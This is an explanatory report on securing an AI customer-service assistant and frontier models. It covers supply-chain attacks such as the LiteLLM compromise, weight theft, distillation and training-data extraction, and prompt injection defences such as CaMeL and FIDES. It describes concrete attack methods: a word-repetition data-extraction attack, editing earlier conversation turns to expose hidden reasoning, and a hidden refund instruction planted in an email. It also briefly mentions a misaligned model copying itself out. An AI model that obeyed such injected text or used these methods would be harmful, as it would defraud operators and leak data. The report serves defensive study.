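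A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed these exact files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that verification confirms the model is exactly what its creators intended. That is true only if the creators knew what they were signing. If somebody poisoned the training data without the publisher noticing, the publisher will sign the backdoored weights and every signature check will pass. The checks will also pass if an attacker alters the weights before signing or takes over the signing account. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so whoever deploys the model should specify the version as well as the publisher.

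Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the publisher's signature no longer matches the shop's model. The shop has to sign the fine-tuned model itself, and the model server should check that signature every time it starts. The shop should keep the signing key under a different account from the model files, for the same reason that it keeps its dataset hashes apart from its data. If a publisher does not sign its models, the shop can record the hashes at the first download. Checking the files against these hashes reveals later changes but not earlier tampering.

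### Inventories and build records

A company cannot check components it doesn't know it has. A software bill of materials is an inventory of every package in a product, with its version and source, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend one for models too. The shop's inventory would include the base model's version, hash and signer, the tokenizer, the fine-tuning set and every software package, including those that other packages install automatically. The inventory does not show whether any listed component is safe, but when news of a compromised package arrives, an employee can use it to find out within minutes whether the assistant uses that package.

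Build provenance is a record of the source, steps and system used to make a file. The build system produces and signs the record, so a programmer cannot simply write a false one. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of this assurance, and Google's 2023 proposal extends it to models. For the shop's model, the record would include the hashes of the base model and the fine-tuning set, and the version of the training code. If the base model later turns out to have a backdoor, the shop can use these records to identify every model it made from that base.

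An outsider can sometimes verify ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source and checking that the result is identical. This is harder for models, because two training runs on the same data usually produce slightly different weights. The differences come from randomness and from small variations in how parallel processors add numbers. Verifying a model's provenance therefore depends more on trusting the system that recorded it.

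### The LiteLLM compromise

An attack on 24 March 2026 shows what these records are for. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface, and a shop like this one might well use it. Attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. The malware searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads.

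The attackers seem to have got in through a security tool. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, trace the attack to Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes its code, did not pin Trivy to a specific version and ran a compromised one. All the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The attackers could use these credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that no malicious code entered the main source code, so a customer who reviewed the public source would have found nothing wrong.

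LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better. The 119,000 downloads would average nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, but programmers normally install LiteLLM only about 1,700 times a minute. Over PyPI's period, the average is about 780 a minute, from which PyPI infers that 40% to 50% of all installations automatically took the newest version.

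Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged image were safe because it specified exact versions of its components. PyPI recommends lock files, which record each package's version and hash so that the installer rejects any package that doesn't match. It also recommends a cooldown, a setting that ignores packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both this attack and a related one on the telnyx package, which lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes. But a cooldown works only if somebody examines new packages during the wait, and it also delays urgent security fixes, so the shop needs a way to let those through.

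Provenance would have helped if LiteLLM had already used it. PyPI can attach a signed statement to each release showing which build system published it, and customers can treat a missing statement as a warning. After the attack, LiteLLM adopted the publishing method that produces these statements. It has also separated its tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments and begun to replace long-lived credentials with short-lived ones.

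At the shop, the same malware on the assistant's server would have collected every password stored there. If those included the refund tool's credentials, the attacker could bypass the model and request refunds directly. At a company that trains its own models, the stolen keys might give the attacker access to the model weights.

### How attackers steal weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The most detailed public study of this threat is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software, stolen passwords and forgotten copies on less secure machines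 to bribery, hidden listening devices and, at the extreme, a military takeover. The list also includes imitating a model by querying it, which requires no break-in. Strong protection against one category does not make up for a gap in another, because an attacker needs only one route to succeed. In an attack tree, the categories would therefore sit below an OR node.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defines a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classes.

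| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, least privilege |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent security layers |
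| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protected processors, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The levels are based on expert judgement, and RAND did not test whether a company with the SL3 measures would stop ten professionals. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says SL5 was not achievable in 2024. The table is more reliable for identifying what a company has neglected than for predicting what its defences will stop.

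### Keeping the weights in

Encryption protects model weights on disk or in transit if the keys are stored elsewhere. But a processor has to work on decrypted weights, so someone who controls the running machine may be able to read them from its memory.

Confidential computing addresses this gap. The hardware sets aside an area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. It also produces a signed statement of which code is running there, a step called attestation. A key server releases the decryption key only if that code is on an approved list. RAND's experts overwhelmingly considered confidential computing the most promising next step, though it was not ready for production use in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still identifies gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate central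 processor, and manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. An attacker might also be able to leak the weights by combining approved operations.

A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights without blocking its replies, because weights are much larger. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the hardware lets out at most one megabyte per second. A thief needs a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. The same connection can carry 250 replies of four kilobytes every second. The limit is much less useful for a small model of eight gigabytes, which a thief could copy in just over two hours. A busy service also needs a higher limit, which shortens the theft. The experts argued heatedly about this control. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and harmful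 to legitimate work.

None of these controls stops an employee who has permission to copy the weights. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2 and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. From SL3 onwards, authorised staff work through software that lets them run or study the model without freely copying its files, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. The approval rule applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege. It stops one bribed employee acting alone, but fails if two employees cooperate or if a colleague approves every request without checking it. Some experts insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

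### What has changed since 2024

Thiergart and colleagues turned RAND's top security level, SL5, into a draft standard, published in March 2026. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their design puts all development on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated zones that run only tested and signed code and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers must go on encrypted storage devices, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

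The draft also sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for those nearest the weights. The task force doubts that private companies can vet people thoroughly enough without government help. It also treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as an insider, but has no specific measures against this yet. This first version mainly covers what companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and processors. The draft is a design for SL5 and provides no evidence that anyone has built it.

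Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Limits on outgoing data are almost useless for protecting these insights because an employee can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation. The 20 experts in their workshop worried most about people, including staff who reveal too much at conferences. They rated compromised software packages as a feasible attack even for amateurs. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving each employee only part of the knowledge, but this makes it harder for researchers to work together.

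### A shop and a frontier laboratory

Theft of weights is a leading threat for a frontier laboratory. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model might cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief could also use a powerful model for attacks that its developer would have blocked. Nobody can recall a copied file, and RAND reports that at least one leading model has already leaked in this way. A laboratory therefore has good reason to accept slower research and expensive buildings for better protection.

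The shop's base model is already public, and RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of such a model. Replacing the fine-tuned version would do more damage than stealing it, because an attacker could then control what 200,000 customers read and which refunds the assistant requests, whereas a thief would gain an assistant that answers questions about kettles well. The shop should therefore spend its limited budget on safe formats, signatures, locked packages and separate credentials before it considers protected processors. The fine-tuned files still need the privacy controls listed in the shop's threat model.

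## Protecting the API against copying, leakage and overload

The shop's assistant answers anyone who writes to it, and each reply reveals a little about the model's weights and uses processor time that the shop pays for. Without breaking in to steal the model's files, an attacker can use permitted questions to train a copy of the model, find out whether a particular record was in its training data, recover some of that data word for word, or keep the servers too busy to answer anyone else.

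### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction means reconstructing a model, or part of one, from its answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that an API could leak a model's weights. In its final step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. Suppose the list has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each list of scores is then a combination of the same 2,000 columns of the matrix. An attacker who collects the scores for a few thousand prompts and counts how many of the lists are linearly independent will get 2,000, the model's internal width. More algebra gives the matrix itself, up to a change of coordinates. If the API returns probabilities for only the top few tokens, the attacker can first rebuild the full scores from extra queries.

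"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. That layer alone is not enough to run a model. Most people who copy models now want the behaviour, which they can get without the weights.

One way to copy a model through its API is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher". The technique is standard, and according to the American think tank CNAS (2026), developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the practice adversarial when it is systematic and unauthorised.

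Even a few hundred of a model's answers can slightly improve a student model trained on them. In *MapSteal* (2026), an attack that chooses its own questions, student models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters gained 1.51, 0.88 and 1.13 percentage points on cybersecurity questions from a budget of about 500 question-and-answer pairs. In the medical part of the study, 40 pairs cost 26 cents, so 500 would cost a little over $3 at that rate.

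Answers that include a model's reasoning are more useful to someone copying the model. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and the second scored 71.8%. Summaries therefore help a copier less, but 71.8% may still be a large gain over the student's score before training.

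### Learning about the training data

Membership inference is working out whether a given record was in the training data. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on, so the attacker compares the probability the model gives the record with the probability from a similar model that wasn't trained on it. The public base model is an almost ideal comparison for the shop's assistant. If the fine-tuning set held only complaints about a medical device, an attacker who established that a customer's email was in the set would learn that the customer owns the device.

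Membership inference is difficult with large models. Duan, Suri and colleagues tested several attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), and in most settings the attacks barely beat random guessing. But those models were trained on a huge dataset for roughly one pass. A small fine-tuning set is more exposed when the model is trained on it several times.

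Membership tests work better when they combine many records, and model owners can use them too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which a model saw its training data to test whether someone else's model descends from it. About 64 million tokens are typically enough to bring the probability of a chance result below one in 1,000, which would cost $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The test can show that one model descends from another, but not whether a particular customer's email was in the training data.

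An attacker does more harm by recovering the training text itself. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). After a while it sometimes stopped and produced other text, which they compared with a large collection of web pages. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 passages that matched word for word. A related attack, model inversion, reconstructs a typical training input rather than an exact one. For example, it can produce a recognisable face from a face-recognition model that reports its confidence.

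### Using up computing power

Two texts of the same length can need very different amounts of computation. In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues searched for slow inputs by repeatedly keeping the ones that took longest to process and varying them. They needed only response times to attack Microsoft's live translation service, and they raised those times from about a millisecond to six seconds.

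Suppose an ordinary email to the shop takes two seconds of server time and the longest permitted one takes 60. Then 1,440 of the longest emails would occupy a server for a day. If the shop automatically rents more servers at $3 an hour, 100,000 such emails would cost it $5,000. A limit on the number of emails would count a long email the same as an ordinary one, so the shop should limit tokens or server time instead. The limit also has to cover the assistant's output and tool calls, because a short email can set off a long chain of lookups.

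### The copying campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described much larger campaigns, attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days.

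OpenAI also reported a distillation attack, in which users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down.

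Dividing the reported volumes by the reported accounts and days shows how little each account had to do.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
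| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| OpenAI's case, two days in July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

A few accounts may have been much busier than these averages, but a programmer using a coding assistant could easily send more than 13 requests a day. Moonshot's traffic was also hard to recognise by its content. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers, so the prompts came from people doing real work.

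The volumes and attributions come from companies describing their competitors. Anthropic cites matching network addresses and request metadata, while Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for linking its core cluster to Moonshot. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the same general accusation in a joint advisory and went further by calling distillation the core of the accused companies' development.

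It is less certain how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure of impact, because a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student worse and finding a useful mixture is a research problem. That is a good reason not to assume that all 151 million exchanges were useful, though Anthropic's coding experiment suggests they weren't worthless.

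### Why a quota depends on the cost of an account

The time an attacker needs under a daily quota is:

days = queries ÷ (accounts × daily limit)

Suppose an attacker wants ten million answers to copy a model, and the limit is 1,000 a day per account. One account would need 10,000 days, or more than 27 years. A hundred accounts would need 100 days, and 10,000 accounts would need one day. The provider could cut the limit to 100, but the attacker could then open ten times as many accounts, while a legitimate researcher who needs 500 answers a day could no longer get them.

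The attacker chooses the number of accounts, so the price of an account matters more than its quota. To finish in ten days at 1,000 queries per account per day, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts. At hypothetical prices of ten cents for a throwaway email address and $50 for a faked or bought identity, these cost $100 if each account needs only an email address and $50,000 if each needs an identity. The identity check therefore multiplies the attacker's cost by 500, while halving the quota would only double it. The check also makes bans more effective, because the attacker has to pay again for every replacement account.

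The shop can run a simple version of this check by giving a full quota only to accounts with a delivered order and letting everyone else ask a few questions a day. This inconveniences people who want to ask something before they buy.

In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) describes a trade-off for large providers between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that attackers exploited most, so some of the burden falls on researchers. People without acceptable documents, or with a good reason to stay anonymous, may lose access altogether.

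People can also get around identity checks. The September report describes services that open accounts with false identities, stolen cards and API keys stolen from other customers. A stolen key gets past the check because its owner has already passed it. SenseTime, another Chinese company in the report, bought transcripts from resellers, so it needed no account for those exchanges.

### Linking accounts to one organisation

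If a provider can show that 5,000 accounts belong to one organisation, it can apply one quota to all of them or ban them together. Anthropic looked for shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Prompts can also reveal a campaign, since a harmless-looking request for expert data analysis becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. The US agencies also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. They suggest that companies pool signals too, because copiers spread their requests over several providers.

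Attackers adapt to this. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Honest users can look linked as well. Students in a university laboratory may share a network, a payment card and an assignment, and banning the group would punish all of them. The provider also has to keep and compare records of who paid, from where and when, which reduces every customer's privacy.

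### Giving less away in each answer

An API that returns only text, without token probabilities, makes both the 2024 attack and membership inference harder. However, researchers lose a simple way to measure how confident a model is, and the ancestry test above needs an extra estimation step. The shop's customers are unaffected because they don't use token probabilities.

For frontier companies, the valuable output is the model's reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt it, but attackers found they could get the model to print its earlier reasoning by editing a previous part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that rejects a request if the messages, tools or system prompt before the reasoning have changed. Honest developers whose programs shorten old conversations or swap tools midway must either rewrite those programs or let the API drop the reasoning, which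 can use many more tokens.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that its new methods cut the amount of data copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The company calls this early evidence, and the figures presumably exclude extraction it fails to detect. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in an internal test, attacks on OpenAI's protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

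An attacker can still search for the rare method that works. In one case in the September report, a company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting reasoning. Claude refused the vast majority, and the company built a larger attack from the few that worked.

O'Shei objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, since strange reasoning is often the earliest sign that an agent is going wrong. Two security goals conflict here, because the text that helps a customer supervise an agent also helps a competitor copy it.

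Another approach leaves the reasoning visible but makes it less useful for training a copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the probabilities from which the model picks each token, so that a student model trained on its output learns less. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) found that collecting up to four times the basic number of answers improved the student, but hardly at all under the strongest adjustment. Stronger adjustment also lowered the teacher's own accuracy, so honest users would get more wrong answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that having a language model rewrite the reasoning while keeping the answer correct strongly hindered copying without hurting the teacher's performance. The rewriting can also plant a watermark that later shows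 up in the student, which gives the owner evidence of copying that has already happened.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering responses only for suspected copiers. This spares most customers, but one who is wrongly suspected gets worse answers and no explanation, whereas an outright block is at least visible. According to 许, Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still mean up to 50,000 a day on a service with 50 million honest daily requests. Anthropic also charges for requests that such classifiers block, to make repeated attempts expensive.

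### Training that limits what a model can reveal

Restrictions on output hide what a model has memorised, whereas differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the model in the first place. During training, the program caps the effect of each example on the weights and adds random noise. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

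Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If δ is negligible and the attacker starts with even odds, no membership attack can be right more than e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is about 52% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1, but over 99.9% for ε = 8, where the formal guarantee is very weak.

The guarantee covers one record, so a customer with 50 emails in the set has much weaker protection unless the shop caps the effect of each customer instead of each email. The noise also makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases, so customers with unusual complaints would get the worst replies. The noise does little against distillation, because a copier wants the general behaviour shared by all the examples. The shop can start more simply by removing names, addresses and duplicate emails before fine-tuning.

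### Spending caps and the patient attacker

A spending cap limits the bill from a flood of expensive requests, but an attacker can use up the budget and block other customers. If the shop caps the assistant at $200 a day and an attacker uses it all by nine in the morning, nobody else gets an answer until midnight. It helps to add smaller caps per account, reserve part of the budget for customers with open orders, and have staff answer the overflow. Among honest customers, those with long, complicated problems will reach the per-account caps first.

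All these limits are much better at stopping bulk use than careful use. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a copy's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains, so cutting ten million answers to 100,000 should seriously hinder a large campaign. An attacker who needs only the 500 answers used in the *MapSteal* experiment can collect them from one account in half a day at 1,000 a day. At 20 a day it takes 25 days, and the account looks like an active customer's. Somebody who wants a single address that the model has memorised may need even fewer questions. A quota low enough to stop that person would make the assistant useless to everyone else, so the shop has to keep the address out of the training data.

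## Limiting what injected instructions can do

Query limits do not stop a hidden instruction in a single email. If the last line of the kettle email instructs the assistant to refund $100 on another purchase, the attacker needs only one ordinary account and one success. The shop can make the model less likely to follow such instructions, but it should also design the rest of the system so that following them does little harm.

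Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, but they are different. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "jailbreaking" to mean getting a model to break its safety rules, and "prompt injection" to mean getting it to treat an attacker's content as instructions. A model that refuses every harmful request might still carry out the hidden refund request, because giving refunds isn't dangerous and is part of the assistant's job.

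### Why marking the data is not enough

A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection, because it receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens. Developers wrap emails in tags and train models to give the system prompt priority over data, but the tags are also tokens, and the priority is only a tendency the model learned from examples. Every token in an email must be able to influence the model's output, or the model couldn't answer the email.

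David C still recommends marking because Microsoft found that it makes injection harder, but he warns against treating any such technique as a cure. Willison (2025) makes the same point in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, arguing that a detector catching 99% of attacks fails as a security measure because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

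Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the problem. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection. He says a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

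### The confused deputy

The 2026 guidance on agents from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners gives a hypothetical example of a confused deputy, a program that outsiders trick into using its privileges on their behalf. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to approve purchases and deal with suppliers. The organisation reviews these permissions only once, at launch, and other agents come to trust whatever the procurement agent does. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection.

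A model that was harder to fool might have prevented this, but narrower permissions would have too, and they are much easier to verify. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes every attack on tool use in the papers it reviewed to the agent trusting the wrong party as the source of its instructions. Chu classified the papers alone, so "every" may be too strong, but the finding fits the procurement case. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. Security teams also have to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

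David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer of the shop may see their own orders and ask for a refund, so the assistant should be able to do only that while it handles the customer's email. The lookup tool takes the customer's identity from the login and returns only that person's orders. The reply tool writes only to the address on the account, and the refund tool can file a request but cannot pay it. A customer who completely controlled the model would then gain little beyond what the shop's website already offers. The drawback is that a person or another system has to approve the refund.

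The agencies also recommend that operators keep a list of approved tools and versions, and that agents never be able to change their own privileges. They recommend a standard format for tool descriptions, without persuasive language, because a model relies partly on these descriptions when it picks a tool and tends to choose tools with persuasive ones.

*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and its German counterpart, also recommends limited access rights, along with transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. Under zero trust, no user or program gets access merely because it is already inside the organisation's network, so the refund tool should not trust the assistant just because both run on the shop's servers.

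### Six design patterns

Some tasks require more than a customer's own privileges, so the designer also has to control how untrusted text can affect the agent's actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The patterns follow this principle to different degrees.

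| Pattern | How it works | Possible use at the shop | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Send the link for changing a password | Trigger the wrong item on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Email today's complaints to the manager | Change what the email says |
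| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Count the reviews that mention a leak | Falsify the answer for one review |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | File a summary that the planning model never sees | Falsify the summary |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Handle a return from email to reply | Falsify values that the program uses |
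| Context minimisation | The system deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer | Turn a question into a price search, then answer from the results | Steer the search |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate context minimisation with a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and tries to manipulate it into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and then deletes the customer's words, so the manipulative text is no longer in the model's context when it writes the quote from the query's results.

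For customer-service chatbots, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. Both are cheap, and the shop could use them for questions about passwords, prices and delivery times. A complaint about a broken kettle is harder to handle, because the assistant has to interpret what the customer wrote and then do something that costs money. All the patterns work by preventing an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. The researchers think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. Their ten case studies describe possible designs, so tests by other researchers have to show how much useful work a restricted agent can still do.

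### A hidden refund request meets CaMeL

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in April 2023. A privileged model makes the plan, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results only by name, such as "summary 1", and ordinary code substitutes the text when a tool needs it.

This protects the plan but not the values in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document at the address given in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker can write in the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant sends the document there even though the plan is unchanged.

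CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, closes this gap. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. When the program combines values, the result inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool. In Bob's case, the policy might allow email to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

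CaMeL trusts whoever sets the task, so at the shop that person cannot be the customer. The shop has to write a standing instruction, such as "read the email in this returns case, refund the order if the email reports damage, and reply". From this, the privileged model might write the following plan without seeing the email:

1. Read the email.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the type of problem, the order number and the amount.
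3. If the problem is damage, call the refund tool with that order number and amount.
4. Send a reply.

Suppose the customer once bought headphones for $100 and the hidden line is an instruction to refund them. The line cannot add another refund to the plan, because the privileged model never reads it. But it may cause the quarantined model to return "damage", the headphones order and $100. The interpreter labels all three values as coming from the customer's email.

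At step 3, the interpreter checks the refund tool's policy, which requires the order number and amount to come from the shop's own records. Both came from the email, so the interpreter refuses the call. Because this check doesn't depend on whether the email looks suspicious, the attacker cannot get past it by rewording the hidden line. The shop's older check of order, customer and amount might have let this refund through, since the headphones order is genuine, belongs to this customer and cost $100.

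The same policy would refuse an honest customer who typed the kettle's order number into the email. The shop can fix this by asking customers to log in and select the order when they open a returns case. The plan then takes the order number from the case and the price from the order database, and the quarantined model reports only the type of problem. The hidden line can now obtain at most $38 for the kettle.

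The email still influences whether the refund happens, because step 3 depends on the reported problem. CaMeL can track this kind of influence too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how CaMeL blocks a sensitive tool call inside a condition that depends on restricted data. A strict policy would therefore block every refund that depends on what a customer says. To issue these refunds, the shop needs either an explicit exception or an employee's approval.

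### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, an older security technique that tracks where data came from and where it may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to an agent called FIDES at Microsoft. They use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, a text based on both may go only to people on both lists:

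{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

At the shop, a customer and support staff may read an order, but only support staff and their manager may read an internal fraud note. A reply that draws on both may go only to support staff, so the system blocks it from reaching the customer.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the integrity policy, an agent may take a consequential action only if the data behind that action is trusted. Under the confidentiality policy, it may send information only to people allowed to read it. The confidentiality policy limits what injected text can cause the agent to leak, but does not stop the text from influencing the agent.

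FIDES is more flexible than a fixed plan because the model can choose its next step after each tool call. It hides untrusted results in variables, which the model can pass to other tools without seeing what they contain. If the model opens a variable, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy may block it from calling consequential tools from then on. To avoid this, the agent can have a quarantined model answer a question about the hidden text with only yes or no. That answer is unlikely to contain an injected instruction, and a policy may allow the agent to act on it.

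This would provide the exception the shop needs for "does the email report damage?" A yes is too short for the customer to use to take over the assistant, but it can still get them $38. The shop should therefore set the exception according to what each answer is worth as well as how much text it can carry.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. It also plants instructions in the data the agent reads and checks whether the agent carries them out.

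Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks and compared it with Randori, their own agent. Each agent attempted each task three times without an attack, and again with each of nine attacks. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks in finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
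| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, checks always on | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

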